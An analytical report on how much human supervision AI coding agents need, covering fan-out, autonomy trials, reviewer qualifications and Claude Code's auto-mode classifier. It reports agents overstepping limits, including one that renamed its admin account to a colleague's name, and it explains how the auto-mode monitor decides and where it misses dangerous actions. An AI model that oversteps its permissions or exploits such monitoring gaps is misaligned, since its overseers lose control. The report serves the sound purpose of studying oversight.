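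With the dashboard, developers felt able to supervise 0.75 more agents than they had actually run, compared with 0.25 more without it. Overconfidence may explain the gap, but the tickets may also have limited how many agents they ran. Two tickets changed the same file and two others had to be done in order, so only four could sensibly run at once. Olsen and Goodrich use the term *task saturation* for when there is no useful work for another robot, even though the person could supervise more. The same limit affects real projects. One developer in the earlier interviews found that reconciling overlapping work in the same codebase took longer than doing the work in sequence would have.

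Neither figure includes the time needed to check the work. The developers did not have to review or merge any code, and the researchers only lightly checked that the changes existed. The developers could probably have supervised fewer agents to a professional standard if they had also had to review the code. When asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose the dashboard and three chose Copilot alone. One said the dashboard left them "not thinking as hard".

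Most of the 16 were fairly new to running agents in parallel. The developers in the interviews, who typically ran three agents, had more practice. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight agents at once, except for one developer who described handing small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions. A developer who ran five or six at a time reported almost constantly answering questions or redirecting agents, which suggests someone close to full utilisation. These numbers are much closer to those from the drone experiments than to Waymo's 43. They are hard to compare with Anthropic's six agent hours per employee hour, which include subagents.

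### Span of control

In management research, *span of control* is the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply the concept to AI agents in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, asking how many agents an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. They don't give a number, which is reasonable because research on human organizations shows that the best span varies with the goal, the field, and how much an organization values reliability compared with cost. For example, one person can supervise more agents that sort routine support tickets than agents that execute financial trades, which are hard to undo.

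Their question includes acceptable performance, which the fan-out formulas leave out. A person can answer six agents promptly, keep them all working, and still approve whatever they produce. Skimming the agents' work raises fan-out, just as it improves the break-even ratio, so a team has to include the detection rate in its definition of acceptable performance.

The team can then find the number by experiment. Olsen and Goodrich describe a method for robots in which they add robots until performance stops improving, and take the number at that point as the fan-out. For agents, the team could give each person two, four and six agents in random order, each for a week and on similar work. It would count the results that are still correct a month later and run a seeded-error test alongside. If six agents produce more accepted work than four but reviewers catch fewer of the planted errors, the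 team's fan-out is below six. Olsen and Goodrich warn that this method needs a large number of trials. A team of four would have to repeat the cycle for months, so it may do better to start with the formula's estimate and test only the numbers on either side of it.

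## Testing whether more autonomy reduces supervision

An agent that works longer between requests frees its supervisor for other work or for supervising more agents. Suppose the illustrative team switches to agents that make one request per task instead of three. Each request takes 2 minutes to answer and 3 to recover from, so the burden falls from 46 minutes a task to 36. If the team then increases its workload from 40 tasks a day to 80, total supervision rises from 30.7 hours a day to 48, which is more than the 32 hours its four people work.

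Whether autonomy has reduced supervision in this example depends on the unit used to measure supervision. The table is based on two more invented assumptions. The new agents work for 45 minutes on each task instead of 30, because they look up answers they used to ask for. They also sometimes guess wrong, so only 60 of their 80 results are usable, whereas all 40 of the old agents' results were usable.

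| Burden | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per task | 46 minutes | 36 minutes | −22% |
| Per agent-hour | 92 minutes | 48 minutes | −48% |
| Per accepted result | 46 minutes | 48 minutes | +4% |
| Per supervisor, per day | 7.7 hours | 12 hours | +57% |

The supervision burden per agent-hour falls the most, but this is partly because the agents take longer, which doesn't save people any time. The burden per accepted result rises whenever more than 22% of the results are unusable, even without counting the work of redoing the failed tasks.

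The burden per supervisor rises only because the team took on more work. At 40 tasks a day, supervision would take 24 hours, 6.7 fewer than before, and it would stay below the old total of 30.7 hours up to 51 tasks a day. Doing more work may well be worth it, but four people can't provide the 48 hours of supervision that 80 tasks require each day. The team could hire two more people, stop at 53 tasks, or spend less time supervising each task. To fit 80 tasks into 32 hours, they would have to save another 12 minutes per task. Taking all of that from review would cut each review from 15 minutes to 3.

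### The case that the burden falls

Agents that need less help make fewer requests, and better agents need fewer interventions and corrections. In late 2025, for example, Anthropic's staff intervened less per session as their agent's success rate on hard tasks rose.

The most direct experimental support comes from a spring 2025 study, *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues), which gave 20 students realistic programming tasks. Each student used both GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested code and answered questions, and OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs programs by itself. The study randomized the order of the tools and gave each student the same type of task with both.

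| | Copilot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
| User's time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The agent halved the time users spent on the work, but the work did not finish sooner. Much of the time saved was in debugging and setting up the software needed to run the code. Students also reported less mental load with the agent, although 55% said they understood Copilot's output better.

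The success rates imply that the times come from only 5 correct solutions with Copilot and 12 with the agent. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the agent look worse than it was. If failures took as long as successes, each correct solution would have taken about 100 minutes of the user's time with Copilot and 21 with the agent. Two other factors could bias the comparison in the agent's favor. Three of the four authors were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, and nobody had to maintain the code afterwards. The experiment is good evidence that delegating a small task can take less time than doing it with an assistant, but it doesn't show what happens when the same agent gets more freedom.

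### The case that the burden rises or moves

The 36-minute figure optimistically assumes that only the number of requests changes. An agent that can answer its own easy questions will still ask the hard ones, so the remaining request may take longer than 2 minutes. Without the earlier questions, the person also knows less about the work when reviewing it. The 10-minute saving would disappear if the average review grew from 15 minutes to 25, or the average correction from 30 minutes to 63.

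An agent's requests for input can also improve the work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research by Shao and colleagues in which collaboration between people and agents improved performance. If an agent stops asking, its supervisor may therefore spend less time on it during the run but more time correcting the result.

Correcting an error could take much more work if people discover it later. In the 95 failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined, the typical error occurred 18% of the way through, and its effect typically took another 67% of the run to become visible. In a one-hour run with those proportions, the agent would go wrong at about minute 11, and the effect would not be visible until about minute 51. The lost 40 minutes are mostly the agent's time, which may matter little, but a person then has to work out which of the later steps depended on the error.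 Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. Many of the runs were short, so the proportions may differ for work that takes a day.

The paper also describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. This run would look easy to supervise in a log of requests, but someone would have to notice the renamed account and restore it.

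Some of the work also moves to other people. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, use the term "reduced-supervision paradox" for what happens when users stop checking each step and the checking moves into permissions, records, stopping points and repair procedures that somebody has to build and maintain. They looked for these in 63 public papers and documents about agents. The agents' use of tools was clearly visible in 40 and their activity records in 37, but a way to recover from a wrong action was clear in only 2. Developers may have recovery procedures they don't publish, so this is weak evidence about how often agents lack them, but it is still a good reason to count everyone's time. If an agent changes a shared record and a colleague spends an hour correcting it, the company's burden has grown even though the user's hasn't.

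### Usage records from 2025

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) used 200,000 transcripts to compare how the company's staff used Claude Code in February and August 2025.

| Average per transcript | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of consecutive actions without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

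The first row gives the longest run in each transcript, so Claude did not typically take 21 actions between messages. Harder tasks also need more actions, which would lengthen the runs even if the agent hadn't improved. The fall in human turns is stronger evidence, because harder tasks would probably need more human input. It probably means that staff steered each task less. But a turn can be a one-word approval or a page of instructions, and a transcript may cover part of a task or several tasks, so the time staff spent supervising could have fallen by much more or much less than a third.

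These averages also can't show whether staff spent less total time supervising. If the number of transcripts grew by more than 51%, the total number of human turns rose. Anthropic sampled proportionally from each period, so its data show changes in the mix of work but not in its volume. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work was work they would not otherwise have done. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Some reported spending much more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code or understand code they had not written.

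This comparison is outdated, since it was made when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were the best models available. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that commits per engineer at Anthropic have grown to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. If agents' share of the commits had stayed the same, supervision time per commit would have had to fall by 80% to keep each engineer's total supervision time constant. Nobody has published the data on supervision time needed to check whether it did.

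Most companies were much more cautious in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents, between July and October of that year, and kept the 86 responses about agents in use or in pilot trials. Of the 60 respondents who said how many steps their agent took before a person stepped in, 68% said at most ten, including 47% who said fewer than five. The paper calls this "human intervention", but it appears to include planned stops, such as requests for approval.

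With 60 answers, the 68% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and the researchers' own networks were probably overrepresented among respondents. The teams' reasons for keeping runs short are more useful. In 20 detailed case studies, teams said they limited the number of steps because problems were complex, the agent's plans were unpredictable, or users needed quick answers. Sixteen of the 20 gave the agent a fixed workflow. Some agents could only read data, and an engineer carried out whatever they recommended. These teams accepted a higher burden in exchange for reliability. The survey didn't measure that burden, and only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with an alternative such as people or ordinary software.

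More recent figures mostly describe coding agents. By June 2026, a quarter of Claude Code sessions bypassed permission checks, which suggests that coding tools now run for well over ten steps. This is little evidence about the insurance and customer service agents in the survey, and the survey's 68% is not a reliable estimate for late 2026.

### What older automation experiments found

Psychologists have studied the same trade-off in simulated cockpits, control rooms and process plants. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They considered a system more automated if it did more of a given job or took over a later stage of the work. The four stages were gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

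The experiments used very different measures, so Onnasch and colleagues converted the results to ranks. They then calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if a measure always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
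| Awareness of what was happening | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |

More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload. It also left people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over when the automation broke down. The workload result was the least consistent. Automation lowered workload in six experiments, had no relationship to it in four, and raised it in two.

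The trade-off was strongest when automation moved from analyzing information to choosing the action. In six experiments that included this change, the correlation with routine performance was +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. The second correlation is less reliable than it appears, because the individual results imply that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure.

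AI agents choose and carry out actions, so they are past this line. The awareness result probably applies to them, because a person who took no part in choosing the steps has less reason to know what they were. The students in *Code with Me or for Me?* who had a better understanding of Copilot's output fit this pattern. The result about failures is harder to apply. In the experiments, the automation broke down and the person had to take over immediately. A language-model agent more often continues working and delivers something plausible but wrong, so the person may not realize that anything has failed.

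The workload result applies least well to AI agents. Operators in these experiments mostly rated their workload while the automation was working properly, whereas much of the burden of an agent comes from checking and repairing its work afterwards. The averages also don't show what happens when people use the time they save to take on twice as many tasks. Onnasch and colleagues expected that people who spent their spare attention on other work would lose track of the automated task. Something similar could happen to the illustrative team at 80 tasks a day.

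Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in ways that can't be predicted from their parts. All but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants, which supports their doubts. Workload findings are mixed in driving too. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some earlier studies found that partly automated driving took about as much mental effort as manual driving. The older research is therefore a good reason to measure awareness and repair as well as workload, but it can't provide a numerical estimate for AI agents.

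### Why existing logs can't settle it

Comparing sessions with high and low agent autonomy can be misleading, because users decide how much autonomy to give partly by how much supervision they expect the task to need. Suppose a team has 100 easy tasks that each take 20 minutes to supervise and 100 hard tasks that each take 60, regardless of autonomy. If the team gives agents full autonomy on 80 of the easy tasks and 20 of the hard ones, supervision averages 28 minutes per task with full autonomy and 52 minutes for the rest.

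| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 80 | 20 | 28 minutes |
| Close supervision | 20 | 80 | 52 minutes |

The log would show a 46% lower burden with full autonomy, entirely because of which tasks the team picked. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* did choose this way, watching agents more or less closely depending on risk, complexity, trust and time pressure. Time pressure is especially misleading, because the log will show a low burden when a user is too busy to supervise.

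Experience causes a similar problem. Experienced Claude Code users turn approvals off more often, but they have probably also learned to write better briefings and to recognize which results need a careful look. If their burden is lower, their skill may be the cause rather than the setting. Trust in agents also changes with events, as when one practitioner became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about them.

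Following the same people over time removes some of these differences. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who didn't, and found that adopters added much more code afterwards. It acknowledges that the timing of adoption wasn't random. An engineer might start using agents when a large new project begins, and would have written more code that month anyway.

The same study found no difference between agent-written and human-written code in how often people later deleted or reverted it. This is some evidence that autonomy doesn't simply postpone the burden. But the same rate across much more code still means more repairs in total. The finding also doesn't show how much review the agents' code needed before anyone accepted it.

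### An experiment that could settle it

A company could test whether more autonomy reduces supervision in its own work by assigning levels of autonomy at random. It would keep the model, tools and standing instructions the same and change only the points at which the agent has to stop.

| Setting | When the agent stops for a person |
|---|---|
| Approve actions | Before every action that changes something |
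| Approve the plan | Once, after drafting a plan, and later only if it is stuck |
| Review at the end | Only when it has finished or can't continue |

The middle setting matters because oversight can change in kind as well as amount. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents that operate websites, with 48 participants. The agent took fewer problematic actions when people supervised through a plan, but these people were not correspondingly better at correcting such an action once it was visible. A trial that compared only more supervision with less could miss this. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) also recommends including work done mainly by people, which would show whether any of the settings is better than doing the task by hand.

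The trial would then run as follows.

1. **Fix the tasks first.** The team writes down each task, its expected difficulty and what counts as an acceptable result before anyone knows the setting. Otherwise people might save their easiest work for the most autonomous agents.
2. **Randomize within each person.** A computer picks the setting separately for each task, balancing easy and hard ones. Everyone works in all three settings, so differences in experience largely cancel out. For a sample of tasks, different people should do the same task in each setting, starting from identical copies of the project.
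3. **Compare by assigned setting.** Some people will turn approvals off halfway through a tedious task. Their results should still count under the setting they were given, or self-selection will return.
4. **Count everyone's minutes.** The total includes the time that colleagues spend on repairs as well as the user's own burden.
5. **Measure missed errors.** The team seeds known errors at the same rate in every setting. Experts who don't know the setting also check a random sample of accepted work. Confidence ratings can't replace this step, as the results of Dissanayake and colleagues show.
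6. **Keep counting after delivery.** The minutes that anyone spends on repairs in the next 90 days, say, count towards the original task.

Yan's study of permission settings offers two useful precedents. Yan registered the data exclusion rules in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing them after seeing the results. At the end, participants marked each action the assistant had carried out as fine, unwanted or uncertain. A test for defects would miss actions that are technically correct but that the user never wanted.

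The trial needs enough tasks to separate a real effect from chance. If the burden varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, the company would need about 250 tasks in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-minute difference between two settings. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of accepted results with a serious fault would take more, about 430 tasks in each setting, or roughly 1,300 for all three. The illustrative team could complete these in 33 working days at its original pace, before the 90 days of follow-up. The result would apply to those four people and their kind of work. A general answer would need many teams and tasks of different lengths, because autonomy might save time on a ten-minute job but lose it on a two-day one.

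Randomizing individual tasks would show the effect on the burden per task, per agent-hour and per accepted result, but not per supervisor, because the trial fixes the workload. To measure the burden per supervisor, the company needs a second stage that assigns whole teams to an autonomy setting for several months and lets them take on as many tasks as they like. If teams with more autonomous agents handle more work, their total hours of supervision could rise even though each task takes less. The seeded errors would show whether supervisors were still checking the work.

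If people spend fewer minutes per accepted result under the most autonomous setting, including later repairs, and miss no more errors, then autonomy has reduced the supervision that the work needs. If they spend fewer minutes but miss more errors, the company can use the break-even defect cost to judge whether the saving is worth it. The result may soon be out of date, because a trial with 90 days of follow-up takes more than four months and companies now replace their models faster than that. To keep the result current, a company could continue to assign the setting at random for a small share of its tasks and start a new comparison whenever the model changes.

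## Finding people who can supervise, and what can replace them

An hour is useful for supervision only if the person working it can judge the agent's work and act on that judgement. A developer who has never worked on the payment system, for example, could spend 15 minutes reviewing a payment change and learn only that the tests pass. The calculations for the illustrative team have so far left out this difference by treating all 32 of its working hours as interchangeable.

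### Counting qualified hours

A supervisor has to know the work well enough to recognize a wrong result, and needs enough time to look for one. They also need access to evidence, such as the agent's changes and sources, and a safe place to run the code. Finally, they need authority, because without it they can approve work but can't do much about a problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists the powers this involves: stopping an agent, pausing a workflow, revoking access to tools, undoing actions and switching to manual work.

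For each kind of work, a company can estimate

*qualified hours* = *people who know the work* × *hours each has free* × *highest sustainable utilisation*

An estimate of how much supervision is available should count only people who have the evidence and authority they need, and should take their free hours from their actual calendars. At Anthropic, technical staff who don't manage anyone spend 16% more time in meetings than they did a year ago, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

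Suppose the illustrative team of four limits supervision to 70% of each person's eight-hour day, or 336 minutes, which is enough for 29 tasks in total. Ten of these tasks involve the payment system, which only one person knows. These figures are invented.

| Minutes per day | Payments (10 tasks) | Other work (19 tasks) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision needed | 460 | 874 | 1,334 |
| Qualified time available | 336 | 1,008 | 1,344 |

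The team is two hours short on payments, although its total hours seem to leave ten minutes to spare. The other three people have two spare hours between them, but they can't fill the gap until one of them learns the payment system. When the payments specialist is on holiday, nobody on the team is qualified to cover payments.

### Whether a supervisor has to be a programmer

Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and the results give some evidence on who can direct a coding agent. Claude inferred the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions, from clues such as file names and vocabulary. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software occupations ended in "verified success", compared with 29% of those by everyone else. Verified success means that Claude judged the user to have achieved their goal and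 found hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. With partial successes included, the rates were 89% and 88%.

Claude also rated each user's expertise in the task. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a reconciliation script must follow counts as an expert, while a senior engineer asking a first question about a new programming language counts as a beginner. Task expertise mattered more than occupation, even among sessions with work of similar type and value.

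| Share of sessions | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Abandoned, among those that ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject may be enough to direct an agent. The size of the gain is uncertain, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. It judged expertise partly by who corrected whom, so a session that went badly could make the user look less expert.

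The study also doesn't show who can catch an agent's errors, because it counts a user as successful even if they commit faulty code, as long as the code passes its tests. The hidden-defect experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is more relevant to review. Advanced programmers did much better than beginners in that experiment, although the two groups had only 13 people in total. The accountant could probably check whether the reconciliation is right, but might not notice that the script exposes customer data. A company could therefore count the accountant's hours as qualified review of the results and require a programmer to review the code.

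Expert users may also create more review work. Claude produced an average of 3,200 words per prompt for experts, compared with 600 for novices.

### Whether using agents erodes the skill

Most people who can judge an agent's work learned how by doing similar work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents removes this practice, so "oversight degrades the overseer". Experts lose skills they no longer use, and newcomers may never develop them. Both then rely more on superficial signs of quality, such as fluent writing. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve whatever looks plausible, developers train agents on those approvals, and later agents become better at looking plausible.

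The argument extends Bainbridge's point about unused skills, and its first steps are convincing. The evidence that this is already happening to people who supervise agents is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite users' own accounts, research linking sustained AI use to poorer critical thinking and vigilance, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. But reduced connectivity during an assisted task doesn't show that someone has lost the ability to work unassisted, and writing an essay differs from checking an agent's work. Their position paper presents no new data, and the feedback loop it describes is a hypothesis.

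In 2025, some of Anthropic's engineers and researchers worried about losing deep technical competence or the ability to supervise Claude, but staff also reported learning faster. A direct test would follow supervisors for a year, have a randomly chosen half do some of their work by hand, and compare how many errors planted in the work each half caught.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate the results a search engine returns, but must authorize an agent's actions partway through a long plan. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. This second reply is less persuasive because newer agents may also make fewer errors.

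Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but note that people need the same fading skills to evaluate an explanation. The improved display in the Microsoft study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saved time without raising the detection rate, which is another reason for caution.

The remedies they propose include regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. Regular work without AI need not take much extra time. If each member of the illustrative team spent four hours a week working by hand, at 60 minutes a task, they would finish 16 tasks between them. Supervising agents on those tasks would have taken 12.3 hours, so the practice would take a net 3.7 of the team's 160 hours. It would also provide the by-hand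 task times needed for the break-even test.

### What fewer junior hires imply

Many future reviewers learn the work in junior jobs. At Anthropic, juniors fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more people with a lot of experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before" (quoted in The Decoder, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*).

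These percentages could fall even if Anthropic were training as many people as before, or more. The company tripled in size in a year, and its number of technical jobs grew, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. If a company with 100 technical staff, 21 of them junior, grew to 300 with 14% junior, it would have 42 juniors, twice as many as before. Similarly, 9% of 300 hires is as many people as 27% of 100. The junior share of staff also falls when juniors are promoted.

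AI is probably part of the reason for the change. In an April 2026 survey described in the same article, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had reduced hiring because of AI. But the company may also have preferred experienced people for other reasons as it grew. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) notes that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the framing of the report and the motives behind it, and that Anthropic was approaching a possible stock market listing.

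Hochstein points out that if the whole industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones. One company can avoid this by recruiting people who trained elsewhere, but not if every company does the same. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. This is some evidence of a wider change, but these companies aren't representative of all employers, and the reduction may not have fallen on juniors.

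Hiring experienced people may improve the quality of review in the short term. A shortage of qualified reviewers would take years to appear, and its severity would depend on how much agents still need human review by then. To protect itself, a company can track every year how many people become qualified to review each kind of work and how many leave.

### What makes review hard to sustain

Even a company with enough qualified people may struggle to keep them interested in reviewing. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching and grading, the tutors reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and each tutor had to give feedback on at least five a week. The researchers sat in on weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors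 four questionnaires.

The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they did the work. But they disliked the repetition, the lack of contact with students, and not knowing whether their feedback changed anything, and one called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

They also had no clear standard for what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed that they had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one chat but not in another. A seeded-error test can't work without such a standard, because nobody can count missed errors until someone has defined an error. Faas and colleagues argue that better software can't settle this, and that the people responsible for the assistant have to decide how it should behave.

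After two months, the researchers added several features to the review software and used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and a page for sharing conversations gave them a sense of community. In the questionnaires, all but one of the tutors reported a greater sense of mastery. But they still doubted that their feedback mattered, perhaps because it had changed the assistant only once.

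The study included only eight tutors on one course, too few to show how common these problems are, and they used the new features for only about three weeks. The assistant was a chatbot that took no actions on the students' behalf, and the study didn't measure how many of its errors the tutors missed. Still, the study is a good reason not to judge a review job by its hours alone. The illustrative team could give its reviewers a weekly list of the corrections that led to new standing instructions for the agents, so they could see what their work had changed.

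### What the EU AI Act requires

European law already requires some of these qualifications for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or grade students. Most coding agents would not count as high-risk. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware that they may be tempted to rely on it too much, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system.

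Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organizations must also monitor the system's operation and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months.

The two articles thus cover knowledge, evidence and authority, but barely address time. Neither sets a maximum number of cases per person, a minimum review time or a required detection rate. A regulator could still argue that one person checking a thousand cases a day is not providing effective oversight, but would have no limit in either article to cite. The only number in Article 14 is the minimum of two people who must, with some exceptions, confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks in general for describing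 what overseers must be able to do but barely addressing whether they realistically can.

Companies also have more time to prepare. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

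### Setting a limit on each reviewer's load

Where the law sets no limit, a company has to set its own. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum sustainable review load per reviewer, risk level and period. Separate limits for each risk level stop a reviewer from working through 40 routine changes and then rushing a database migration.

They don't suggest a number, but they describe a test that could help find one. The company takes past cases, gives experts ample time to establish the right answers, and then checks how many errors reviewers catch at their normal workload. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors with plenty of time but only 40% on an ordinary day, a lower load might recover some of the 20-point difference. The errors they miss even with plenty of time are a problem of knowledge or evidence, which a lower load won't fix.

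Reid and colleagues also list six signals to track. Most of them are ambiguous on their own.

| Signal | Possible sign of overload | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the approval queue | Requests wait longer | A reviewer is on holiday |
| Approvals per hour | The rate rises | The requests have become simpler |
| Time spent on each item | It falls | Reviewers have better tools |
| Share passed to someone else | It falls because reviewers stop asking | Reviewers have learned more |
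| Share of the agent's decisions overruled | It falls | The agent has improved |
| Detection rate for seeded errors | It falls | The new seeded errors are harder |

The last signal helps interpret the others. If reviewers spend less time on each item and also catch fewer seeded errors of similar difficulty, they are probably checking less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that managers track reading time can leave the page open without reading it.

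When the load exceeds the limit, Reid and colleagues recommend slowing the work down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. At 40 tasks a day, the illustrative team is 11 tasks over its limit of 29. Delaying the extra tasks would leave 55 waiting after a five-day week, so delay works only for temporary peaks. If the load stays that high, the team has to give its agents 11 fewer tasks a day or hire two more people, at least one of whom should know the payment system.

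Reid and colleagues also suggest having people make a share of decisions themselves to maintain their skills. For low-risk actions that are easy to undo, they suggest leaving the checking to an automated policy.

### Automated review as a substitute

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second language model to replace most human approvals. The agent can read files and make edits within the project without this model's approval. For most other actions, such as running commands, the model decides whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

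When the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and asks the user. If it is running from a script with no user present, the run ends. Anthropic reported these error rates for an early version.

| Test | Number of actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from staff use | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
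| Real cases in which an agent overstepped | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday mistakes, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but misclassified the user as having agreed to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found a significantly higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because auto mode doesn't check some file edits.

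Even so, auto mode probably catches more than people who approve almost everything. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, it missed 11% of dangerous commands, while the testers missed 86%. If such testers also checked every command, the misses would fall only to about 9.5%, assuming the two make their errors independently. But Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and doesn't recommend it as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

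*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Supervision time may not fall as much. Even if auto mode removed two of the illustrative team's three requests per task, 36 minutes of supervision would remain. Review and correction would take 24 of those minutes, because auto mode checks whether an action is safe and authorized, but not whether the finished work is right. The ten payment tasks would still need 360 minutes of the specialist's time, 24 more than the limit.

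The customers Vorwerck interviewed also kept some approvals for themselves. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. One at Gusto, a business software company, manually checks each action when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. The vendor chose these customers, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that auto mode is safe, but their exceptions show which actions they still want to check themselves.

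Someone also has to configure the check. Auto mode comes with more than 20 default rules about what to block, but initially treats only the project the user is working in as trusted. The company has to specify which other systems and services belong to it, and add any rules or exceptions it needs. The check will block legitimate work if the company trusts too little, and may let data leave the company if it trusts too much.

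The company then has to audit the results, and someone has to read the blocked actions to see how many were false alarms. Counting them isn't enough, because a session with 40 checked actions and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action has a 15% chance of including a blocked action even if the agent does nothing dangerous. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions included a blocked action and takes this as evidence that the check is effective, but false alarms alone could produce that figure.

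Missed actions are harder to find. If 1% of actions are dangerous and the check misses 17% of them, an auditor would have to read about 580 allowed actions, on average, to find one miss. It would be much quicker to plant dangerous actions in an isolated environment and see whether the check catches them. Choosing realistic test actions and judging the results requires people who know the company's systems, so the audit uses some of the qualified staff time that auto mode saves.
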